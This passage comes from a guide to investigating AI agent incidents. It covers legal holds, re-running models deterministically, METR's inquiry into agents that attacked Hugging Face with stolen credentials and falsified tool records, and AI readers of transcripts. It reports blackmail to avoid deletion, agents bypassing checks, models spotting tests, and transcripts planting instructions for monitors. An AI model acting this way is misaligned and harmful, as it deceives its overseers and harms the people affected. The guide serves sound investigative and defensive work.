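If all three answers are yes, the consequences depend on the harm to the other side and on intent. If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order only what is needed to cure that harm, such as making the party pay for extra searches or letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge may impose severe penalties only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the records, and gross carelessness isn't enough. The judge may then presume that the records were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may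 or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database on 1 May, the customer threatens to sue on 3 May, and the operator's logs expire after 30 days. Unless someone intervenes, the logs from the incident will expire on 31 May. If a cloud provider has a full copy, Rule 37(e) imposes no penalty. If there is no copy and the loss hurts the customer's case, the judge can order a remedy. If a manager let the logs expire in order to get rid of them, the operator could lose the whole case.

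If an AI agent deletes its own logs without being told to, the company running it might escape the severe penalties, because the rule concerns the intent of a party to the lawsuit and an agent is not a party. But if the company knew that the agent was deleting logs and left it running, a judge could easily find that the company had not taken reasonable steps to preserve them.

Data in a computer's memory can also count as evidence. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the operators of a file-sharing site to start saving server data that existed only briefly in memory, but did not punish them for failing to save it earlier. An AI operator would probably not face penalties for losing a KV cache in the first minutes of an incident, but a court might order it to start recording similar data.

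### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A preservation duty can cover the data of many people who are not involved in the dispute. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete.

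The order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and many business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to users uninvolved in the case, and that the publishers were only speculating about what the deleted chats contained. The publishers' best reply was that nobody could test their theory once the chats were deleted. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI said it kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

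The parties later agreed to end the order, and Judge Wang approved this on 9 October. OpenAI no longer had to save new data after 26 September, about four and a half months after the order began. It still had to keep the data already saved under the order and continue preserving chats from accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. If the parties had agreed on a sampling method at the start, OpenAI might not have had to keep the deleted chats of millions of people.

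### Keeping personal data without keeping everything

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can often have their data erased, but a company may keep data that it needs to establish, pursue or defend a legal claim, or that EU or member-state law requires it to keep. A US court order doesn't count as such a law, so a company facing one should ask the court early for a narrow order.

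A hold is easiest to justify if it has a narrow scope, restricted access and an end date. For a chatbot with three million conversations a day, suspending all deletion for six months would preserve about 540 million conversations. If the incident involved 60 accounts over three days, the operator could instead keep those accounts' conversations from the surrounding month and a random sample of 10,000 other conversations for comparison. The operator should choose the sample before deletion resumes and record the method, because an investigator can't correct a biased sample after the other conversations have been deleted.

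The preserved data belongs in a separate store, with a short list of people who may open it and a log of each access. If an affected user asks for erasure, the operator can remove the conversation from the live product, keep the preserved copy, and tell the user why. If the operator has to remove part of a sealed file, it should record the original hash, describe what it removed, and hash the new version.

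Someone should review the hold every 90 days and release it once the data is no longer needed for any claim or inquiry. The Code's five-year period applies to documentation of the incident, so it doesn't justify keeping every raw conversation that long.

### A timeline for one developer

Suppose a Californian company uses its own frontier model to build a system that prioritises emergency calls, and sells it to fire services in the EU. The system went on sale in January 2028, after the delayed rules for this use took effect. An agent in the system closes calls without permission and overrides dispatchers who try to reopen them, and a caller dies. The agent has also copied callers' records to an outside server. The company learns all this at 09:00 UTC on Monday 6 March 2028. The table assumes that the current deadlines still apply and that the California and New York laws cover the incident.

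| Day | What falls due | Evidence and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (6 March) | Legal hold; notice to the fire service about the copied records | Isolate the system, stop all deletion, and start copying memory, logs, weights and settings |
| 1 (7 March) | California alert by 09:00 if lives are still at imminent risk | Finish the copies and give their hashes to an outsider |
| 2 (8 March) | Nothing yet, but a good day for an initial AI Act report | Describe the planned repair in the report; start it only after sending the report |
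| 3 (9 March) | New York report; the fire service's report to its data-protection authority | Test the repair on a working copy |
| 5 (11 March) | First Code of Practice report, for the cybersecurity breach | Narrow the hold on unrelated callers' data |
| 10 (16 March) | Last day for the AI Act report and the Code report on the death | Update both with the findings so far |
| 15 (21 March) | California's ordinary report | Keep the sealed copies |

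In this case, the company sends its AI Act report to the AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gave the AI Office supervision of systems that a company builds on its own model. The Act allows an incomplete first report, so the company has no reason to wait until day 10. The AI Office has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, so if the report arrives on day 2, it has until 15 March. Article 73(6) doesn't require the company to leave the original system untouched for that week, but doing so would give the AI Office time to ask for a test or another copy.

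Meanwhile, the fire service can dispatch by hand or use an earlier version on separate machines, provided the company has checked that the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. If the company must repair the original at once, it should keep the unrepaired version and record the time of each change.

The first follow-up report under the Code is due by 8 April, four weeks after the report on the breach. The legal hold lasts longer, because the caller's family may sue months later. By then the company should have deleted the unrelated callers' data and kept only the records that the claim or the authorities may need.

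## Re-running and probing a copy of the model

Investigators can test a working copy as often as their budget allows, because doing so changes neither the sealed evidence nor the live system. They usually want to know whether the model would repeat the behaviour and what caused it. One run rarely answers either question, because a model can respond differently to the same input and some harmful behaviour is rare.

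### Three kinds of re-run

| Test | What investigators do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Give the model the recorded text up to a chosen step and see what it does next | Whether this model, given this text, tends to take the recorded action | Why it does so, and how often agents reach that step |
| Re-run in a rebuilt environment | Restore the files and tools and let the model do the whole task again | How often the behaviour arises under those conditions | Which condition caused it |
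| Changed-condition test | Repeat either test with one suspected cause removed | Whether that cause affects the rate | Whether other causes would have been enough without it |

Exact replay needs the least preparation and is also a good check on the manifest. If the model's replies look nothing like the recorded ones, the investigators may have the wrong checkpoint or an incomplete prompt. Rebuilding the environment takes much more preparation. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post on investigating why models misbehave, the minimum is the full message history and file system snapshots. Even these may not be enough if the model used outside services that have since changed.

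In the Hugging Face case, an exact replay could start when an agent first read the message board. The replay would need no other agents because the messages it read are in its transcript, whereas a full re-run would need hundreds. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack began quickly joined in. If an agent never attacks anyone when run alone in a sandbox, we can infer little about what it would do among many others.

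Falsified tool results must also be handled differently in the two tests. The agents received the false results, so an exact replay has to include them. In a rebuilt environment, the same command would return the true result, and the run would diverge from the original at that point.

### Precautions

A model that has already broken out of one sandbox may try to break out of the next, and investigators can also mislead themselves. These precautions deal with both problems:

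- Use working copies only, of the sandbox files and agent memory as well as the weights. Restore them to the same starting state before every run, or one run's notes may influence the next.
- Allow no live network. If a test needs a website, put a copy of it on the isolated machines.
- Simulate the tools. A stand-in payment function can record an attempted transfer without moving any money. When the model repeats a recorded call, the stand-in can return the recorded result. For new calls, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model produce the result. Such results are guesses, so the log should mark them.
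- Write the test plan beforehand. It should define what counts as a recurrence and fix the settings, the number of runs and the conditions to change. An examiner who tries 20 irrelevant changes, each with a 5% chance of appearing to matter by luck, has a 64% chance of at least one false discovery.
- Keep every run, including crashes and runs in which nothing happened. Nobody can calculate a rate from the interesting runs alone.

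### Why the same input can give different outputs

The temperature setting controls how randomly the serving program picks each word. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so the same input should always give the same reply, but on a busy server the replies often differ.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to the server's load. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

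A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the GPU splits up long sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. This usually changes the results only slightly. But if two candidate words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

Re-running the same prompt can produce a different reply because the number of other requests in the batch varies, according to Thinking Machines Lab. Users can't see that number, and operators rarely record it. Engineers often blame the GPU's parallel processors for finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab says the calculations that produce a reply almost never depend on which processor finishes first. It gives the example of a program that repeats one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets exactly the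 same result each time.

The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with replies of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. The next words gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in the other eight.

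The lab then replaced the relevant GPU programs with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a much smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds on the ordinary server and 55 seconds on the deterministic one. Improving one of the programs cut the deterministic server's time to 42 seconds.

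### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang now offer a deterministic mode based on this idea. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. vLLM's mode works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips, and the tested models include DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Some unusually shaped models can still give varying results on several GPUs.

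SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says its deterministic mode also works above temperature zero. Each request carries a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so the same input and seed give the same reply. SGLang includes a test that operators can run to check this on their own machines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials with the mode off, and only one in every test with it on. The mode slowed the server by an average of 34% with the two faster of its three attention programs.

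Some operations and workloads slow down far more. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant matrix multiplication can be up to 36.2 times slower than the standard version, and proposes controlling the shape of the batches instead. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed determinism cut the output of a whole batch by 56%. Operators have good reason to leave deterministic mode off in ordinary service, so it was probably off during the incident.

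Deterministic mode makes new runs repeatable, so another examiner can check them exactly. It can't recreate a reply from a server that ran in ordinary mode, because the deterministic programs add the numbers in a different order. It also doesn't remove every difference between two installations. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that dividing a model among a different number of GPUs can also change its replies. *Vosti* (2026) adds that even a perfectly consistent GPU program won't help unless the scheduler and cache supply the same input each time. An investigator who rebuilds the environment should match the number of GPUs and the cache settings as well as the software versions.

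### What a failed reproduction proves

Suppose investigators re-run an agent's task 200 times and the harmful action never recurs. As with the samples of tool records, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked. More exactly, it is the rate p at which the chance of no recurrence in 200 independent runs falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

The investigators can therefore rule out rates above about 1.5%, but not a rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would pass all 200 runs 82% of the time. If the operator ran it 20,000 times, the action would occur about 20 times. The investigators would need 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once.

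The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. In deterministic mode, 200 runs with the same input and seed produce the same result, so they provide no more evidence than one run. Investigators should give each run a different seed and record the seeds. The limit also applies only to the conditions they tested. If the original agent had a budget of millions of tokens and the test stopped after 100,000, even a million clean runs could miss behaviour that appears late.

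When a full re-run takes too long, or the action is too rare to study that way, investigators can replay from the recorded text just before the decision. An agent that deletes a database in one full run out of 1,000 may do so in one out of three replays that start one step before the deletion. That higher rate applies only to runs that have already reached that point, so reporting it as the overall rate would greatly exaggerate the danger.

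### Removing one suspected cause

Changed-condition tests are the most direct way to find out why a model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises work by Hopman and colleagues on a scenario in which models blackmail people who threaten to delete them. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing" its goals. When the researchers removed this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction explains much of the behaviour, but the remaining 18% needs another explanation.

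The post separates misalignment, in which a model knowingly acts against the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realising. The distinction affects the repair because a filter that blocks dangerous commands may be enough for a confused model, but a misaligned one may look for a way around it.

An investigation of the model Kimi K2 Thinking, also described in the post, used several tests to separate these explanations. The model had to set up an automatic check on some code and then save its work. The code already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check against its instructions, often after remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. The researchers tested three predictions:

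1. If the model was avoiding work, fewer errors should lead to fewer workarounds. They did.
2. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes advise someone else in the same position not to fix the errors. It never did.
3. If it knew the user would object, it should try to hide what it had done, for example by choosing a narrow review that would miss the workaround. It never did this more often after cheating than after honest work.

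The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that the third test's result could be misleading, since the model might have recognised the test or not understood the choice. The first of the three tests is the most convincing, because the researchers varied the suspected cause gradually and the behaviour changed with it.

For the Hugging Face attack, the most obvious condition to change is task difficulty. METR says that agents with impossible tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way. Investigators could give a copy of the model only solvable tasks and see whether it still looks for the message board. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR also describes a programming task on which Claude Opus 4.6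 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once the task was hard enough. A re-run with easier tasks could miss such behaviour.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. A handful of runs can reveal a fall from 86% to 18% in how often the model takes an action. At the usual 5% significance level, investigators need roughly 320 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 13% to 6.5%. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, they need about 47,000 of each, so it is usually better to start from a later step where the action is more common.

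### When the model recognises a test

A copy run in a laboratory may behave differently from the original because details in its input reveal that the situation isn't real. For example, the customer may be called Jane Doe, the files may all have the same date, or a simulated website's responses may be too neat. Training can teach a model to behave especially well when such signs are present, or to treat the task as a puzzle.

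Models are fairly good at noticing these signs. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real example, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on agents' transcripts than on ordinary chats, which is a concern for anyone re-running an agent. The study doesn't show whether models consider the question without being asked, or change their behaviour as a result.

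Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse rather than better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognised that a scenario was testing for a particular bad action and then deliberately took it. Another investigation found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its surroundings as a simulation without consequences and played along. A high rate of bad behaviour in the laboratory may therefore overstate the danger in ordinary use.

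Examiners have several ways to check for this:

- They can search the reasoning text for remarks about tests and compare the runs that contain them with those that don't. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of remarks proves little.
- They can make the scenario more realistic, for example by using real file histories, and see whether the rate changes.
- They can add a plain statement that the situation is a test, or remove an obvious clue, and keep everything else the same.
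- They can show a separate copy the opening of a test run and of the original run and ask which looks artificial. If the copy can't tell them apart, the rebuilt environment is probably good enough.

The Hugging Face incident happened during a test, and the agents knew they were being tested. They attacked partly to learn how the scorer worked. A re-run with no signs of a test would leave out one likely cause of the attack, so investigators should try to reproduce what the agents believed at the time.

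### Why a model's explanation is not testimony

The easiest experiment is to ask the model why it acted as it did. A fresh copy has no memory of the incident, but if investigators give it the transcript, it can suggest a reason, as any other reader could. If they reopen the original session, the model still produces its explanation after the event, and the wording of the question can shape the answer. For example, "Were you trying to avoid being shut down?" may produce a confession that "What happened here?" would not.

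Even an explanation given immediately afterwards can be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal calculations estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one.

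A simple check is to give the same transcript and question to an unrelated model. If it gives the same explanation, the first model's answer is not evidence of special knowledge of its own motives. The answers can still suggest ideas to test.

Reasoning text from the original run is better evidence, because the model wrote it before acting and the text could influence what followed. It can still leave out the real cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

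A model can also state a reason that made no difference to its action. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Investigators can test a stated reason in a similar way by removing or replacing the sentence, letting the model continue from that point a few hundred times, and comparing the results with an equal number of continuations from the original text. If the action occurs at the same rate, the sentence probably didn't drive it, although the same idea may appear elsewhere in the text.

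### METR's proposal for investigating propensities

On 28 July 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, defines propensity as what models will try to do. Propensity differs from capability, which is what models can do if they try.

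The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposed inquiry in two parts. In the first, investigators would examine which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In the second, they would look for the cause in training by examining whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause.

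These questions require different experiments. To test whether agents would go further, investigators need to run every model involved and vary the situation, perhaps by offering a more harmful shortcut or making detection less likely. To find the origin, they would use a language model to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, METR also suggests ablation, which means removing part of the training data and measuring how the resulting model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepts that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

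METR's own investigation in August was of the narrower kind. Its agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have caused more severe harm. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model. OpenAI had restricted access to that model, so the investigators couldn't test an explanation by re-running it under different conditions.

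A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests on the message board. To test this explanation, investigators could search for training examples in which a model earned a reward by following another agent's request. They could then train one copy of the model with those examples and one without, give both the same board messages, and compare how many agents running on each copy join the attack.

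Both the search and the ablation can go wrong. Suppose a search covers ten million training examples, of which 1,000 are relevant. If the classifier finds 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of the others, it will return about 900 correct results and 10,000 false ones. Investigators would have to check a sample before quoting the total. Ablation, which means retraining the model without the suspect data, gives stronger evidence because it changes the suspected cause directly. Retraining a frontier model from the start would be extremely expensive, but investigators can restart from a checkpoint saved before the suspect data, or use a smaller model. A smaller model may not learn the behaviour. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so each version needs several runs.

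### Looking inside the model

Investigators who have the weights can also study activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text. They can usually recompute these, like the KV cache, from the weights and the recorded text.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a pattern in the activations. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained one on honest and dishonest statements and tested it on the model Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies in the test scenarios, but the researchers still judged it too weak to be a robust defence. A probe may respond to something that accompanies deception, such as talk about deception, and its error rate on one model or task may not apply to another. In an inquiry, a high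 reading is a reason to look closely at a passage, but it doesn't prove what the model intended.

Changing the activations gives better evidence of cause than only observing them. Investigators can suppress a pattern associated with recognising a test, for example, and see whether the model then behaves worse. They should also suppress a random pattern of the same strength, because any large disturbance can make a model act strangely. Similar tests work on the weights. If a fault disappears when investigators remove an adapter or return to the checkpoint before fine-tuning, the fault came from that stage of training, though not necessarily from any particular example.

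Training-data attribution tries to find the training example that taught the model the harmful behaviour. One common method, influence functions, estimates without retraining the model how its output would change if an example had counted for slightly more or less in training. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. The method can also rank an example highly because it shares a topic with the harmful reply, even if it didn't teach the behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating attribution and activation analysis as indicators rather than automatic proof of cause.

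The two approaches work best together, with attribution narrowing the search and retraining testing the result. For the financial assistant that steered clients towards a fraudulent product, attribution might pick out 200 suspicious examples from a fine-tuning set of 50,000. The provider could then repeat the fine-tuning without those 200, and again without 200 examples chosen at random. If only removing the suspicious examples stops the steering, and does so in several training runs, the provider has good evidence that they caused it.

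## Using AI models to read the evidence

Before investigators can replay a decision, they have to find it in the transcripts. For the Hugging Face incident, the three investigators from METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, puts the text at roughly 10,000 novels, which would take about 40 years to read at one novel per working day. The estimate of 10,000 is probably low. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, the total would be nearer 50,000 novels.

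The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They read many of the board's messages themselves, as well as parts of the transcripts, usually ones the agents had picked out.

### How METR and Redwood divided the work

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so GPT-5.6 Sol read each transcript one context window at a time. In each sweep of the transcripts, it looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote a report. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set.

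OpenAI at first let them process 40 million tokens a minute. It raised the limit to 180 million for their second visit and 400 million for the third. At an assumed five million tokens per transcript, one sweep covers 6.5 billion tokens, which takes:

At 40 million a minute: 6,500 ÷ 40 ≈ 163 minutes, or about 33 hours for twelve sweeps

At 400 million a minute: 6,500 ÷ 400 ≈ 16 minutes, or just over 3 hours for twelve sweeps

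The third visit lasted two days, and working under the original limit would have taken up most of that time. METR estimates that the whole investigation used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of the models), which OpenAI provided for free.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could read properly. For example, they had no time to go through much of the material from the sweeps on joint projects and team structures.

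OpenAI also had to switch off GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers for dangerous cyber activity because they interfered with the analysis. If an outside investigator uses an ordinary account, a model might refuse to read the evidence of a hack.

### What the AI readers got wrong

Some of the errors were simple. An agent preparing a draft chart left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten examples, but only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records. A later search found them, except for those of PHASEONE10841, the agent that had set up the message board.

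The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI reader that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which meant the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved the job.

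In an article carried by The Indian Express, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' code words often confused it. For instance, the agents called themselves "poisoned" after seeing an answer they were not supposed to have.

This credulity affects some of METR's findings more than others. METR could check the number of agents on the board against the messages themselves, but its finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from humans depends on sweeps by a model that tended to describe agents too kindly. METR acknowledges that its anecdotes may be too charitable about deception and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

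METR also could not rule out that the AI models reading the evidence had lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and reading about agents that worked together against the rules might have encouraged it to do the same. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have noticed them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who did most of the transcript analysis, later wrote that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage. Deception therefore has the least support of these concerns, though it is also the hardest to rule out by asking the same model to check its own work.

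METR replies that an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. It also thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Both claims are plausible. Even in six months, three people could not have read the transcripts, but they could have checked far more of the AI readers' work.

Greenblatt says the team checked the most important claims by hand and asked the agents to set out their evidence clearly enough to verify. Even so, the investigators were missing key parts of the story until almost the end, partly because the first set of transcripts was incomplete. He concludes that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at explaining them, though this is one researcher's impression.

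### How accurate AI readers are

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI readers with human graders. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched agents' transcripts for four kinds of flaw in the tests the agents were taking, and people then reviewed a sample of 742. The table gives each model's sensitivity, the share of flawed cases it flagged.

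| Flaw in the test | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could get at the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% |
| The answer was easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% |
| The agent's tools were broken | 74% | 17% | 78% |

Reviewing every case that either model flags finds the most flaws, but people would also have to check false alarms on 13 to 20% of the sound cases.

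Some of these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools runs from 0 to 46%. The human graders could also see the models' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The percentages don't apply directly to METR's work, because both models are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and a flawed test differs from a misbehaving agent. But they do show that a model can be good at finding one kind of problem and poor at finding another.

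An AI model's accuracy can also depend on the length of the session it reviews. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven AI monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, a drop that their short-session results did not predict. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues mathematically that an AI judge's error rates on one agent's transcripts don't generally carry over to another's, though its method still needs testing on live AI judges. Investigators should therefore measure a model's accuracy on transcripts from their own case.

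### Checks on AI readers

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Require an exact transcript line for every claim | Invented events and quotations | Omissions, and real lines that the model misinterprets |
| Have people read a random sample without seeing the AI's labels | Missed cases and false alarms | Very rare cases, and whatever the people overlook |
| Plant known cases | Behaviour the model can't recognise | Real cases that are subtler than the planted ones |
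| Use a second model from another developer | Errors and biases specific to one family of models | Mistakes that both models make |
| Write prompts that don't suggest the answer | Findings that merely echo the investigator's theory | Bias that comes from the transcript |
| Store every prompt and output | Selective reporting and unrecorded changes of method | Errors that nobody looks for |

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and other organisations recommend most of these checks. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends having AI models cite the relevant lines, because models sometimes describe content that clearly isn't there. A simple program can confirm that a quotation matches the cited line. A person still has to read the surrounding text, because a model could quote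 the malicious change to the Hugging Face repository accurately and still call it harmless.

People who know what the AI found tend to look for the same thing, which is the reason for blind reading. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) offers a good example to follow. Two groups of people labelled 150 agent runs without seeing the AI judges' output or each other's labels.

Planted cases are useful for testing a model when real ones are rare. An investigator can copy some ordinary transcripts, falsify one tool result in each, mix them with the working copies and count how many the model finds. The planted copies need a clear entry in the evidence log so that nobody mistakes them for real evidence. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests AI judges this way and lists blind spots to look for, such as missing an agent's call to a tool that didn't exist.

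Planting an error in a transcript can leave a trace that makes the error too easy to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes one set of transcripts in which the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the planted error. A model could find the error by noticing the gap, without understanding what went wrong.

A second copy of the same model is a weak check, as the second opinion about "the board" showed. Dubois and colleagues note that models sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. METR names two models in its methods, GPT-5.6 Sol and the related GPT-5.6 Terra, both from OpenAI. A model from another developer would have better tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was too lenient in judging models from its own family. People could then have used disagreements between the two to decide which passages to read.

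A model told to "Find evidence that the agent deceived its operator" may produce some even if the agent deceived no one. A more neutral prompt is "What did the agent tell its operator, and what did it do? Quote both." Investigators can also run a sample of the evidence through the model twice, with prompts that lean in opposite directions, and count how many answers change.

Stored prompts and outputs let others see which searches the investigators ran, including those that found nothing. METR's list of searches from its first visit ends with "some other sweeps we no longer recall". The record should also include the model's version and settings. If the developer retires that model, investigators have to repeat the accuracy checks on its replacement.

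### Estimating how many cases the AI missed

Suppose a classifier flags 96 of 1,300 transcripts as containing altered records, the same numbers as in METR's search. The rest of this example is invented. People read 100 of the 1,204 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find that 2 contain altered records. If every flag is right:

Missed transcripts: 1,204 × 2/100 ≈ 24

Altered transcripts in total: 96 + 24 = 120

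Share the classifier found: 96 ÷ 120 = 80%

Two finds are too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson interval for 2 out of 100 is about 0.55% to 7.0%, so the classifier may have missed between 7 and 84 altered transcripts and found between 53% and 94% of them. If people read 400 unflagged transcripts and found 8 altered ones, the estimated share the classifier found would still be 80%, but the range would narrow to about 67% to 89%.

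People should also check the flagged transcripts. If only 90% of the flags are right, the estimated total of altered transcripts falls from about 120 to 110, and the share the model found falls slightly, to 78%. If human readers notice only four out of five altered transcripts, the number the model missed is closer to 30 than 24.

Nobody could do this check as described on transcripts as long as METR's. One person reading full-time would need more than 12 years to get through 100 transcripts of five million tokens each. People would have to read random passages instead, and few of those would contain an altered record.

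A better method is to sample more heavily from the passages likely to have been altered and then correct for the uneven sampling, as Mohl and colleagues did when they chose transcripts for human review. For example, people might read one in 10 of the passages where an agent discusses tampering and one in 1,000 of the others. Each altered passage they find then counts as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. Because a single find in the second group adds 1,000 to the estimated total, the investigators should report a range along with the estimate.

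A sweep may find nothing even when the transcripts contain real cases. If a classifier catches half of all cases and the transcripts contain three, it has a 12.5% chance of missing all three. At 17% sensitivity, the weakest result in Mohl and colleagues' table, the chance is 57%. These figures assume that misses are independent. If all three agents used the same trick and the classifier can't recognise it, it will probably miss all of them.

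### Protecting the analysis and the data

Agents' transcripts are full of instructions, and an AI reader may follow them. Dubois and colleagues found that their AI readers sometimes continued the task in a transcript instead of grading the transcript. The researchers fixed this by making the context clearer in the prompt. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the researchers took a similar precaution by telling the AI reader to treat transcripts as data and never as instructions.

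An agent could also write instructions for an AI reader on purpose. The OpenAI agents already wanted to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. Telling the model to ignore instructions may not be enough, so investigators can take further precautions:

- Give the AI reader read-only access to a working copy, with no network and no tools it doesn't need.
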